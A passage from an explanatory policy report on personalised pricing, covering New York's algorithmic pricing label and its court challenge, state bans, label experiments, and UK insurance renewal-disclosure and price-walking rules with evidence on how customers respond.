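This is the better argument for disclosure in insurance, though it doesn't justify disclosing every factor equally. If the driver's credit relativity went up because somebody else's unpaid bill was on her credit report, she could get the error corrected, but only if she knew that credit had raised her premium. If her area's relativity went up because of thefts, knowing this would help her only if she was willing to move or park somewhere else.

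An insurer could reply that she can get other quotes. That would help her avoid a premium that only one insurer charges, but not the surcharge for the unpaid bill, because other insurers will probably look at the same report and add a similar one.

A narrower version of the deception argument may also apply to insurance. Drivers expect premiums to vary with risk, and the FTC describes premiums that way, but probably few drivers expect an insurer to add 8% because they seldom shop around. If the driver pays $962.28 and takes the whole premium as a measure of her risk, she is mistaken about its basis. The mistake could cost her the extra $71.28, because she would have no reason to think another insurer would charge less. The FTC objects to retailers who mislead customers about the basis of a price, but it hasn't extended the point to insurers.

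### Whether a label is compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In July 2025 the National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued New York's attorney general, Letitia James, to stop the label. In its complaint, the federation (2025) objected that the Act forced retailers to express "a misleading and controverted government-scripted opinion". It argued that no facts showed algorithmic pricing to be deceptive or harmful, and that the law already prohibited discrimination and price gouging. It also complained that the state had exempted large sectors without findings to justify the exemptions.

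Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, reproduces long extracts from his opinion in *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025). The outcome depended heavily on which test he applied. Under intermediate scrutiny, a law that restricts commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest without restricting too much speech. An easier test applies to a law that only makes firms disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. Such a law must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

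The easier test is named after *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that a seller has little constitutional interest in withholding facts from customers.

Rakoff found New York's label factual because the Act requires it only when an algorithm has used personal data to set the price, so the label is accurate whenever a firm must show it. The retailers argued that an accurate sentence can still mislead. They relied on a federal appeals court decision in the western US that struck down a warning that the weedkiller glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer. Scientists disagreed about whether it did, and ordinary readers would not have realised that "known" had a special legal meaning. Rakoff replied that the retailers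 hadn't identified any word in New York's label whose ordinary meaning made it false. They had objected to "algorithm" and "personal data", but he took this as a preference for other words.

Rakoff rejected more briefly the argument that the label was controversial. Restaurants in New York City had objected to printing calorie counts because they didn't want to suggest that calories mattered more than other things about food, and the appeals court had upheld the requirement anyway. He considered a retailer's dislike of the label no better as an objection. Retailers could also argue beside the label that algorithmic pricing benefits customers. Finally, he held that the state didn't have to show that retailers' advertisements were misleading. It could require information that matters to customers, who would learn from the label that other people might be getting a different price.

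The retailers' best argument is that a shopper who sees a sentence in capital letters about her personal data may well assume she is being overcharged, even when the shop has given her a discount. Rakoff called such predictions speculative, but he was deciding whether to dismiss the case, before the retailers could present evidence. Experiments on labels could show how shoppers react more reliably than a judge can predict from a complaint.

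The retailers appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, at the end of October 2025. According to the New York Attorney General, they concede that the label is literally true, but one of their arguments is that customers will take it to mean that the shop has calculated the most they would pay, or has used their medical records or Social Security numbers. The state answered in February 2026 that the label doesn't disclose how the algorithm worked or which data it used, and that retailers can add an explanation. The state may well win with this argument, but it also supports the complaint that customers learn very little from the label.

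The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, backs the retailers, and its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025), lists the appeal as pending. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, has also urged the court to reverse Rakoff's decision, and objected in its own *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) that New York had not shown any public harm from the advertisements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center supports the state.

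A duty to disclose the basis of a price and the types of data behind it would probably face the easier test too, because these are facts about the firm's own prices. It would also weaken the retailers' main objection, since customers are less likely to imagine that the firm used medical records if the notice names purchase history. But a longer notice costs more to write and may help rivals, so a firm could argue more strongly that it is unduly burdensome.

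### From disclosure to bans

New York's legislature didn't wait for the appeal. In June 2026, less than seven months after the label became compulsory, it passed the One Fair Price Act, which would delete the label requirement and ban the practice. Several other lawmakers have gone straight to a ban, mostly on groceries:

| Place | What the ban covers | Status when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services | Enacted in 2026 |
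| Connecticut | Similar to Maryland, with a separate duty to disclose personalised pricing | Enacted in 2026 |
| New Jersey | Groceries | Signed on 23 July 2026 |
| Seattle | Personalised pricing by businesses in the city | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York State | Most goods and services | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor |
| New York City | Retailers and other businesses | Passed by the council on 12 November 2026 |

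The descriptions of Maryland's and Connecticut's laws come from a law firm's commentary, WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). New Jersey's law covers data that shops collect online and through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also froze the introduction of new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). On its own, a shelf label can only show everyone the same price, so the freeze mainly affects dynamic pricing.

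Supporters of bans object that disclosure leaves customers to protect themselves. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Smalley that people find it "viscerally offensive" when a seller sizes up their willingness to pay. If being sized up is the harm, a notice makes customers aware of it but does not remove it.

Some customers also cannot act on the information. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower from a ride-hailing company, who reported that its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way to get home. The same is true in some of the FTC's examples of personalised pricing that would raise concerns without disclosure, such as a higher fare to hospital for a passenger whose data suggests a life-threatening emergency, or a higher room rate for a guest on the way to a funeral. Both customers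 could read a full account of the basis for the price and still have to pay it. The FTC declined to take a position on whether a personalised price can be unfair even with full disclosure.

Opponents object that a ban also eliminates discounts. The Business Council of New York State (2026) warned that an earlier version of the One Fair Price Act would affect birthday and purchase-anniversary offers. The legislature partly addressed this by adding exceptions. These take up more of the amended bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), than the ban itself. A firm could still offer birthday discounts, as well as discounts for loyalty programme members and for groups such as students or veterans whose members identify themselves. It could also base discounts on a customer's earlier purchases from the same firm, if it disclosed this and didn't combine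 the purchase history with other data.

These exceptions roughly follow the economics of the seller whose three customers would pay $10, $7 and $4. The seller could keep its $7 price and give the third customer a student discount, but it could not use data about the first customer to charge her $10. It could try to get round the ban, though, by raising its ordinary price to $10 and giving the other two discounts.

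The bill makes this harder in two ways. The firm must have openly offered the ordinary price to the public for a substantial and recent period. It must also publish the conditions for each personal discount and give the discount to anyone who meets them, so the first customer could read the conditions and try to qualify. The ban therefore relies on disclosure. Customers would learn much more about the permitted discounts than they do from the present label, because they would see the actual rule.

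WSGR Data Advisor also describes a duty to disclose dynamic pricing, but the amended text defines that term and never uses it. Penalties would be up to $5,000 for the first violation and $20,000 for each later one. The attorney general would no longer have to send a warning letter and wait to see whether the firm complies. But violations would be as hard to detect as they are now, because she would still need to find out which data went into a price.

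The Act would keep the exemption for insurers word for word. It would stop a grocer from charging a shopper more because she doesn't compare prices, but insurance law would determine whether her car insurer could do the same.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill, which was still unsigned in mid-November. In *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026), Consumer Reports called on her to strengthen and sign it, while other supporters feared she would weaken it through amendments. The Act would take effect 180 days after becoming law, so if she signed on the last possible day, the label would remain compulsory until the end of June 2027.

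New York City's council passed its own bill by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exceptions for loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as students. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but the bill had not yet become law when Smalley reported on it the next day. Grace Gedye, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports who worked on the bill, expects that some firms that have to change their pricing for the city's eight million people may do the same nationwide.

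A ban may be easier to challenge in court than a label. On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni, of the same federal court as Rakoff, temporarily blocked a New York provision that barred landlords from using certain software's recommendations to set rents. Devlin (2026) explains in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* that Caproni treated the recommendations as commercial speech and found that the restriction would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, though she called it a "close call". Devlin, a lawyer who advises advertisers, considers the One Fair Price Act one of the laws most vulnerable to this reasoning.

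The state would have a reasonable answer. In a 2017 case about credit card surcharges, the Supreme Court distinguished between laws on how sellers communicate their prices, which regulate speech, and ordinary laws on how much they may collect, which regulate conduct. The Act's central prohibition, on setting prices with personal data, looks more like a regulation of conduct. Its separate prohibition on advertising such prices is more vulnerable. If Hochul signs the bill, the retailers' appeal over the label will probably become moot once the ban takes effect, and the Second Circuit may never decide whether a state can require such a label.

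## Whether customers notice disclosures and shop around

A disclosure can help a shopper get a better price only if she notices it, understands it, looks for another price, and then switches or bargains. The best evidence on these steps comes from laboratory tests of labels and from Britain, where since 2017 insurers have had to show renewing customers last year's premium. Many people drop out at every step. The British rule probably saved customers money anyway, mostly because insurers changed their prices.

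### Labels that few people see

In October 2019, researchers from the Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI) in Dublin asked 210 adults to shop on laptops, and in March 2020 they repeated the experiment with 210 adults in Santiago, Chile. The OECD commissioned the work, which Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing*. Participants first did a task that revealed personal information related to how much they might pay. They then made purchases, some of them real, from two simulated online shops in neighbouring browser tabs. The shops sold equivalent goods, but one personalised some of its prices, up or down.

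A third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw repeated notices in the personalised shop that it had used their personal data to calculate the price. The rest saw the same notices with an added sentence, which told them that the price might be higher or lower than other customers paid. Afterwards the researchers asked what people remembered. They counted recall strictly, including only people who mentioned the notice themselves or picked its content from a list, and then more generously, adding those who mentioned it after reading a definition of personalised pricing. Tscheke (2022), in *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness*, reports the rates:

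| Who recalled the notice | Dublin, short notice | Dublin, longer notice | Santiago, short notice | Santiago, longer notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 6% | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Generous count | 21% | 38% | 12% | 15% |

Most people in every group missed the notice, even on the generous count. The extra sentence helped in Dublin, but the differences in Santiago were small enough to be due to chance. People also rated, from 1 to 7, how aware they had been of personalised pricing while shopping. The median was 2 in Dublin and 1 in Santiago.

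Neither notice changed what people bought. In the tasks where the personalised shop charged more, participants paid 2% more on average than they would have in the other shop. Julienne and colleagues report no effect, while the abstract of the OECD's *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* is more cautious and "cannot confirm a significant effect". That caution is sensible, because with only about 70 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and a 2% difference gave shoppers little reason to look closely. But the experiment also made the notice unusually easy to act on, because it kept reappearing and the other shop was one click away.

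The participants failed to avoid personalised pricing because most of them didn't know it was happening, not because they were indifferent to it. Two in three of the Dublin participants, and slightly more than half of the Santiago ones, were against letting online shops personalise prices at all, and most called it unfair even when it led to a discount.

More prominent notices work better. Tscheke describes a European Commission experiment with 6,580 people, some of whom saw notices at several points, from the search results to the page where they confirmed the purchase. With notices, 41.4% correctly identified how the site had personalised what they saw, compared with 28.9% without them. Among people whom the site charged more, the share rose from 30% to 50%. In a Dutch test of labels marking search results as paid for, moving the label and changing its wording and colour raised the share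 who noticed it from 9% to 31%. Changing only the wording and colour raised it to 15%.

The effect of New York's label therefore depends a good deal on where firms put it. The law requires it at or near the price, but that leaves room for small print. In January 2026 the state's attorney general wrote to Instacart, suggesting that its notices may not have been "clear and conspicuous", according to Proskauer. The wording may matter too. New York's sentence is closer to the short notice in the experiment than to the longer one, since it doesn't mention that other customers may pay a different price. Judge Rakoff assumed that shoppers would work this out when he upheld the law, but the results from Dublin cast doubt on that.

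There seems to be no published study of how New Yorkers have behaved since the label took effect in November 2025. Researchers could do one fairly easily with a delivery platform's records, by comparing orders just before and after the label appeared, or orders on either side of the state line.

### What people take a label to mean

People who notice a label may misunderstand it. In focus groups on personalised pricing run by the American Economic Liberties Project (2026), a US campaign group, many participants at first confused the practice with inflation. They complained about the cost of groceries and housing, and needed someone to explain the difference between a price that rises for everyone and a price that is higher for them. Almost all then wanted the practice banned, or at least a clear disclaimer and a way to opt out. The group was testing its own messages, so its findings are a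 poor guide to how strongly the public feels, but it had no reason to invent the confusion. A shopper who makes the same mistake might read New York's label as another sign of rising prices everywhere, and see no point in looking elsewhere.

The word "algorithm" in a price disclosure may also have the unintended effect of making customers less likely to object. The retailers suing New York predict the opposite. In a study described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024), more than 350 people imagined shopping for insurance from a company that varied its prices with customers' age, gender and social status. Those told that an algorithm set the prices thought them fairer than those told that a sales manager did. The purchases were imaginary, so the result may not hold in shops.

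Notices can change behaviour when people can see what to do about the price. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) offered online participants a $10 gift card in each of up to four rounds, starting at a price of $7. Each purchase raised the next round's price by $1, and each refusal lowered it by $1. Everyone knew that an algorithm set the prices, but only some were told that their own purchases could change them. Some people without this notice refused cards they would otherwise have bought, in order to get a lower price later, and people with the notice did so more. The experiment was a favourable test of disclosure because the price responded within minutes to a single choice. A grocery shopper who learns that a shop used her "personal data" has no idea which of her actions affected the price.

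### Last year's premium beside this year's

Most British home and motor policies renew automatically unless the customer acts, and the insurer sends a letter with the new price about a month beforehand. This makes price walking (raising the price at each renewal) easy, because a customer who does nothing accepts the increase. *Encouraging consumers to act at renewal* (Adams, Baker and colleagues, 2015), by economists at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that customers of five years' standing at three home insurers paid on average 70% more than new ones. One home insurer also supplied its expected cost of claims, which didn't rise with how long a customer had stayed.

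Competition doesn't necessarily stop insurers from charging loyal customers more. Adams and colleagues compare the home insurance market to a 2006 model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in which firms sell a main product cheaply and earn the money back on extras that inattentive customers don't expect. In insurance, renewals are the equivalent of the extras. Insurers compete hard for new customers by offering discounts, which they fund with the money they make from loyal ones. They may therefore earn no more than a normal profit, while customers who switch every year pay less at the expense of those who don't.

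The FCA tested whether a better renewal letter would help by trying several versions on more than 300,000 customers of one home insurer and two motor insurers between July 2014 and February 2015. The insurers assigned the letters by a digit in the customer's postcode or policy number, which made the groups comparable. One version printed last year's premium next to the new one. Others used simpler language or bullet points, or came with a guide to shopping around or a glossary of insurance terms. One motor insurer also sent some customers reminders two weeks later.

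Among 160,000 customers with combined buildings and contents cover, showing last year's premium raised the share who switched or negotiated by 3.2 percentage points. For commercial reasons, Adams and colleagues say only that the normal share was between 18% and 28%, so they report the relative increase as 11% to 18%. That range comes from the undisclosed normal share and is not a margin of error. The effect grew with the price rise, from 1.2 points in the quarter of customers with the smallest changes to 4.7 points in each of the two quarters with the largest. For customers with contents cover alone, there was no clear effect on average, but the increase was 2.9 points in the quarter with the steepest rises.

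Showing customers last year's premium helped because they didn't remember it. In a survey of home customers who had renewed after getting the ordinary letter, only 19% could give last year's premium to within 10%, and 58% said they didn't know it. Many also misjudged the time and savings involved in shopping around. Half of those who hadn't shopped around thought it would have taken more than an hour, but it took that long for only 31% of those who had. Only 2% of those who hadn't shopped around expected to save more than £50, but 59% of those who had bargained successfully saved more than that. People who bargain may have the most to gain, so the last comparison probably exaggerates how much customers underestimated the savings.

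Many customers also didn't read their renewal letter closely. Of the home insurance customers in the same survey, 28% had read it in detail, 44% had skimmed it or read the first page, and the rest hadn't read it or didn't remember getting one. Neither the glossary nor the guide to shopping around, which explained exactly what customers needed to do, affected switching at any of the three insurers. The bullet points slightly reduced switching at the home insurer.

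At one motor insurer, by contrast, last year's figure made no measurable difference to switching. There, 47% of customers switched or negotiated anyway, and the average premium hadn't risen, so the figure gave most people no reason to worry. In a survey, however, the share who said they had shopped around was 7.3 points higher among customers who saw the figure and 10.6 points higher among those who got a reminder letter. Only 7.4% of the people approached answered, but it is plausible that more people looked for other prices and many decided they already had a good deal. At the second motor insurer, the quarter of customers with the steepest rises did switch more, by 4.5 points, but the trial had only 9,000 customers, so this could have been chance.

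The motor result is a failure if the aim is to get people to switch, but partly a success if the aim is to help them make informed choices, because a customer who checks and stays has lost only her time.

### When every insurer had to do it

From April 2017 the FCA required insurers to print last year's premium in every renewal notice and remind customers that they could compare prices. From the fourth renewal onwards, insurers had to add a stronger message. The FCA expected the rule to increase switching in home insurance and leave motor unchanged, as in the trial. *An evaluation of our general insurance renewal transparency intervention* (Charles, Gaglani and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse.

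Measuring the effect was hard, because every insurer had to obey the rule and nobody was left out for comparison. Charles and colleagues used differences in when insurers had changed their notices and how clearly they had done it. They scored 620 notices from 31 brands out of 100, and by April 2018 only 13 brands scored above 50. They then analysed 22 million transactions to see whether prices and switching had moved differently at the firms with early or clear notices. Their estimates, compared with what would have happened without the rule, were:

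| | Home | Motor | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium increase at renewal | £2 to £9 smaller | £1 to £6 smaller | £4 larger |
| Share who switched or negotiated | 0.8 to 3.0 points lower | 1.3 to 1.7 points higher | 1.2 points higher |
| Customers' gain per year | −£5m to £154m | £51m to £182m | −£7m to −£5m |

In total, customers saved between £39 million and £330 million a year, with a central estimate of £185 million. Insurers spent about £30 million adapting to the rule and £4 million a year after that, so even the lowest estimate of savings would have covered the cost within a year.

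Most of the saving came from insurers raising renewal prices by less. Using the midpoint of each range, smaller increases account for about £150 million of the £185 million, and extra switching and bargaining for about £35 million. A trial couldn't have detected this effect, because insurers had little reason to change their pricing when some customers were getting a different letter for a few months. Once every customer could see the increase, large increases became riskier for insurers, which probably also benefited customers who never read the letter.

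The fall in home switching is relative to the model's estimate of what would otherwise have happened. The actual share of home customers who switched or negotiated rose slightly, from 25.8% to 26.6%. Switching may have fallen against this estimate because insurers had made it less worthwhile. The average home premium went up by about £16 at renewal, and home customers told the FCA they would need to save £29 on average to switch. Motor premiums went up by nearly £60, and motor customers wanted to save £30. Home quotes also take more effort, since customers have to look up details such as the locks on their doors.

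For a home customer, though, £16 is the wrong number to compare with £29. If her premium had risen by £16 a year for six years, she would be paying £96 more than when she joined, but each letter would show only the latest £16. How much she could save by leaving depends on the new-customer price, which the notice didn't include. Adams and colleagues had considered disclosing that price and thought it might prompt more people to shop around, but worried that it would be complicated and have side effects. A truthful notice can therefore reassure the customers who have lost the most money to price walking.

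In pet insurance, the disclosure rule made renewal increases about £4 larger. Charles and colleagues suggest that insurers may have expected more customers to leave or bargain, and raised their opening offers to recover the money from those who didn't, though they admit this is hard to establish from their data. Pet owners are also less free to switch, because a new insurer may not cover an illness the animal already has.

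The £185 million estimate is much less certain than it looks. Insurers that wrote clear notices may have differed in other ways from those that didn't, and a few firms may have driven the results. The money is also a transfer from insurers to customers, so insurers could have recovered some of it by raising prices for new customers. Charles and colleagues saw no notable rise in new customers' prices, but they didn't test whether the rule had affected those prices. The direction of the effect on home and motor prices is better supported than its size.

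### Banning price walking

Price walking, the practice of raising premiums at each renewal, continued after the disclosure rule took effect in 2017. In 2019, the FCA estimated that six million home and motor insurance customers were paying too much. Most insurers were adjusting their prices for demand. Customers who paid high premiums were also less likely to understand how renewing affected the price, so disclosure probably helped them least, although they needed it most.

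When the FCA tied renewal prices to new customers' prices in January 2022, it also required insurers to make it easier to stop a policy from renewing automatically. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, studied about a tenth of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers from 2019 to early 2024. Average prices, without adjusting for inflation, were:

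| | New customers | Existing customers |
|---|---|---|
| Home, 2019–2021 | £176.64 | £272.02 |
| Home, from 2022 | £222.36 | £271.53 |
| Motor, 2019–2021 | £458.24 | £437.48 |
| Motor, from 2022 | £569.38 | £460.19 |

The gap between what new and existing customers paid for home insurance almost halved, from £95.38 to £49.17, nearly all because new customers paid about £46 more. Existing customers' average price barely changed, but this was an improvement for them when inflation was high. Insurers' expected cost of claims on a home policy rose from £92 to £138, so they earned a smaller margin at the same price.

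In motor insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices widened after the ban, and the FCA counts this as a success too. Because long-standing customers tend to be safer drivers, their premiums should be lower. Before the ban they paid about the same as new customers, so insurers made much more money on them. Afterwards their prices reflected more of the difference in risk.

A ban could raise prices overall if insurers stopped competing so hard for new customers. To separate the ban's effect from inflation and the pandemic, Chan and colleagues compared price changes for policies whose prices had risen steeply with each year of loyalty before 2022 with those for policies that had seen little of this price walking. They estimated that the ban cut the average motor premium by £6.63, with a range from £0.68 to £12.59. They found no statistically significant effect in home insurance,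 which could mean that there was none or that their method was not sensitive enough to detect it.

The £6.63 reduction saves motor customers about £185 million a year, which happens to match the central figure for the 2017 rule across three markets. Over ten years the saving is about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3 billion. The FCA had expected savings of £2.5 billion in motor and £1.7 billion in home. The reduction is also only slightly more than the £1 to £6 that Charles and colleagues credited to disclosure in motor insurance, though the methods are too different for a strict comparison. The ban mainly changed who pays, but the FCA doesn't know how many of the loyal customers who gained were vulnerable and how many were well off and too busy to care, or how many of those who lost their discounts were poor.

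The ban was more expensive to comply with. Eleven insurers reported their costs to the FCA, and by its averages they spent about £61 million in total adapting to the whole package, including about £38 million on the price rule. That is twice what the FCA estimated the entire market had spent on the 2017 notices. Small firms reported average one-off costs of £5.0 million, against an expected £2.2 million, and large firms £6.3 million, against an expected £9.4 million. Yearly costs were higher than expected for both, at £0.8 million and £1.2 million. Reporting was voluntary, and firms with high costs may have been more likely to reply, so these averages are probably too high for the whole market.

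Some customers also no longer had to switch to avoid being overcharged. Between 2020 and 2022, long-standing customers became less likely to leave their insurer and newer customers more likely. The overall rate hardly changed, going from 26% to 25% in home insurance and from 39% to 40% in motor insurance. A fall in switching is partly what the FCA wanted from this ban, though it would be a bad sign if a disclosure rule caused it.

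Insurers can still charge loyal customers more. They can run several brands, sell each cheaply until it has enough customers, then raise its price for everybody and start again with another brand. They can also launch a cheaper basic policy for new customers and keep existing ones on the old policy under a grander name. The number of basic "essentials" car policies has almost tripled since the ban, according to the comparison site Go.Compare. That may also be because households were short of money, and Chan and colleagues found no sign that insurers had removed features from their standard policies. Where margins still rose with loyalty, FCA supervisors mostly traced this to errors or lawful causes. For example, people who don't mind paying more when they first buy also tend to stay, and an insurer may charge them a higher margin from the start.

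### What this means for lists of factors

The British rule made insurers disclose the old price but not the reasons for the new one, so it is indirect evidence on whether customers would use a list of factors. The trial suggests that people respond much more to a comparison they can take in at a glance than to an explanation. But the leaflets and the glossary were the same for everyone, while a factor list is about the customer's own premium. The FCA never tested a letter with personal reasons.

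Disclosing the reasons for a price could make customers more or less likely to shop around. If an insurer disclosed only last year's premium, the driver whose premium rose from $675 to $891 would see that she was paying $216 more. If it added that her credit history was a main cause, she might decide that the increase was her own fault, or that every insurer would charge it, and renew. If it added instead that it had revised its rates, she would have a better reason to think that a rival might be cheaper. A list of factors could therefore reduce switching among some customers and increase it among others, and the average would hide both effects.

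Washington State won't easily be able to tell whether disclosing the factors makes customers shop around, because its notices will also show the old and new premiums. If more people shop around, the cause might be the two prices alone, an effect already seen in Britain. The state could find out by borrowing the FCA's method. Insurers could use the last digit of the policy number to decide which customers get only the two prices and which also get the factors, then count how many in each group leave.

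The trial supports Washington's decision to send automatic notices only for increases of 10% or more, since customers with steep rises responded most. But a threshold has the same weakness as the British notice. A premium that rose by 9% every year would be 54% higher after five years without triggering a notice. An insurer that wanted to raise prices gradually would have a reason to keep each increase just below the threshold.

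American drivers may also find it harder to act on what they learn. In Britain, a customer who didn't like her renewal letter could get many quotes by filling in one form on a price comparison website. These sites sold 60% of the motor policies in the FCA's sample before the ban and 66% afterwards. Where a driver has to approach insurers one by one, the same notice would probably lead to less switching, and insurers would have less reason to fear it.

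## How customers respond once they know the factors

A customer who knows the factors behind a price can try to change them as well as shop around. With insurance, she might lower her real risk, for example by driving less or fitting an alarm, or she might change only what the insurer sees, by giving a relative's address or describing her job differently. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, note that organisations often defend secrecy by warning that people will "game the system". They use "gaming" only for behaviour that makes someone look more deserving than she is, so by their definition a driver who slows down because her insurer rewards it isn't gaming.

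### When a change pays

A customer has a reason to make either kind of change if the saving on her premium is worth more to her than the money and effort it takes. The driver whose premium rose to $891 has a credit relativity of 1.50. Getting back to last year's 1.25 would cut her premium to $742.50, saving her $148.50 a year. If the cause is somebody else's unpaid bill on her credit report, that saving easily justifies an hour spent disputing it. If she would have to pay $300 in fees to reorganise her debts, she comes out ahead only if the lower relativity lasts more than two years.

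Customers who lie about a pricing factor risk having a claim refused. Suppose the driver gave an address in an area with a relativity of 1.00 instead of her own 1.32. Her premium would fall by $216 to $675. Suppose also that she has a 5% chance of making a $7,000 claim, and that half the time the insurer would discover the false address and refuse to pay. Her expected loss is $175, so she gains $41 on average, though not many people would accept a one in forty chance of a $7,000 bill for that amount. If the insurer always found out, her expected loss would be $350, which is more than the $216 she saves.

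A customer who knows the factors behind a price can see what to change, and if she also knows their weights, she can judge whether the saving is worth the trouble. In US car insurance, a determined customer can already learn much of this from rate filings, or by entering two different job titles into an online quote form to see which is cheaper. Sending customers the same information would therefore help cheats less than it might seem. It would help them more with formulas the public can't see, such as a vendor's scoring model.

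### Who pays for a false answer

Suppose an insurer covers fifty drivers who each cost $400 a year in claims and fifty who each cost $800, and charges each group its own average. If twenty of the high-cost drivers pass as low-cost ones, the low-cost group's average rises to about $514, but if those twenty drivers actually come to cost $400 each, the average stays at $400.

| | Drivers in the cheap group | Premium in the cheap group | Premium in the costly group | Total claims |
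|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers truthfully | 50 | $400 | $800 | $60,000 |
| Twenty costly drivers pass as cheap | 70 | $514 | $800 | $60,000 |
| Twenty costly drivers lower their risk | 70 | $400 | $800 | $52,000 |

At first the insurer bears the loss, collecting $8,000 too little until it notices that the cheap group's claims have risen. Once it corrects its prices, the loss shifts to the honest cheap drivers. Each of the fifty pays $114 more than before, and each of the twenty who lied pays $286 less. If more than thirty costly drivers passed as cheap, the premium would rise above $550, the most the cheap drivers were willing to pay, and they would start to leave, which is called adverse selection.

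Lies also make the factor less useful. When everyone answers truthfully, the costly group's claims are twice those of the cheap group. After twenty false answers, they are only 1.56 times as high, although nobody's driving has changed. The insurer may then underestimate how much the factor matters.

### How well people game a price

Bó, Chen and Hakimov (2024), in *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy*, tested whether people can game a personalised price. The product was a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning £5. The researchers first asked 804 people in the United States to choose how much they would pay for the ticket and to answer two surveys. One survey had ten questions about risk, such as what they would do if an investment lost 14% of its value, and the other asked them to rate ten film genres. The researchers used the answers to build a pricing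 model for each survey, and found that film ratings predicted what people would pay nearly as well as the risk questions did. They then gave one of the two surveys to each of about 600 new participants, half of them getting the risk questions, and told them that a statistical model would use their answers to set the price of the ticket.

Participants changed their answers to the risk questions and got lower prices. Seven of the ten answers differed from those of the first group in ways that suggest manipulation, and the price averaged £1.93. Only two of the ten film ratings differed, the predictions didn't fall, and the price averaged £2.01. Bó and colleagues later compared the same participants with people who knew that the price was fixed in advance. In that comparison, four risk answers and no film ratings showed signs of manipulation, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the risk answers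 still showed more signs of it than the film ratings. Participants weren't very skilful at manipulating their answers. Many claimed to expect a big rise in income, although people who expect one tend to pay more for the ticket. This would have worked against them if the final model had included that question.

Participants knew only that a model would set the price, which is about as much as New York's label tells a shopper. That was enough for them to game the risk questions. A list of factors would have made much more difference to the people rating films. If the researchers had disclosed that fans of crime films tended to pay more for the ticket, participants could easily have given crime films a low rating to get a lower price. Disclosure is most likely to encourage gaming when a factor is easy to change and its link to the price isn't obvious. Some British insurers have used a customer's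 browser and the time of day she buys, which both fit this description. If customers knew which browser got lower quotes, many would switch to it first. But if the factor stays secret, customers who happen to use the wrong browser keep paying more unless they hear a rumour about it.

Participants could also pay 10p to hide their answers and get the standard price of £1.85. Fewer people did this for the film ratings (23%) than for the risk questions (31%), although the film ratings led to higher prices. Among those who didn't hide their answers, 67% in the risk group made the right choice, compared with 24% in the film group. People seem to assume that data with no obvious connection to a product can't affect its price. This is a reason to tell them that it does, even though some would use the knowledge to manipulate the price.

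Explaining an algorithm doesn't always make people better at gaming it. Bó and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jeanne Hagenbach and Aurélien Salas, in which participants could hide some of their answers to stop an algorithm from guessing another answer. Those who were told how the algorithm worked made worse choices.

People have cheated for larger sums outside the laboratory. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two cases involving official data on households' living standards. Adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for benefits.

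Insurers can more easily catch false answers, at least about addresses and cars, because they check outside records that cover both, as Jin and Vasserman (2021) explain in *Buying Data from Consumers*. It is harder to estimate how many false answers get through, because an insurer may look closely at an address only after a claim, so its records miss most of the people who lied and never claimed. Mileage is a forecast, and a driver who expected to cover 6,000 miles and covered 9,000 may have been honest. Job titles are vaguer still, because an office manager can truthfully call herself an administrator. If the insurer prices the two titles differently, it has created the problem by dividing one job into two.

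### What drivers do when the insurer is watching

Recorded driving is much harder to fake than an answer on a form, and it provides the best evidence on whether customers lower their real risk once they know which factors affect their price.

Jin and Vasserman studied a large US insurer's monitoring programme, using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car for up to six months in return for a possible discount. The insurer told them it tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking. It disclosed the average and range of discounts, but not how each behaviour affected the discount. Drivers could see their trips online, and the device could beep when they did something that counted against them.

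Drivers who volunteered to be monitored by their insurer made about 30% fewer claims during monitoring than afterwards, after adjusting for the change over the same period among drivers who hadn't signed up. This improvement accounted for 64% of the difference in claims between the two groups in the first six months. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. The 30% probably overstates how much the average driver would improve, since only about 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and they may have been the ones who found it easiest to improve. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked being monitored as much as losing $93, so for most people the change came with a burden that the claims figures don't include.

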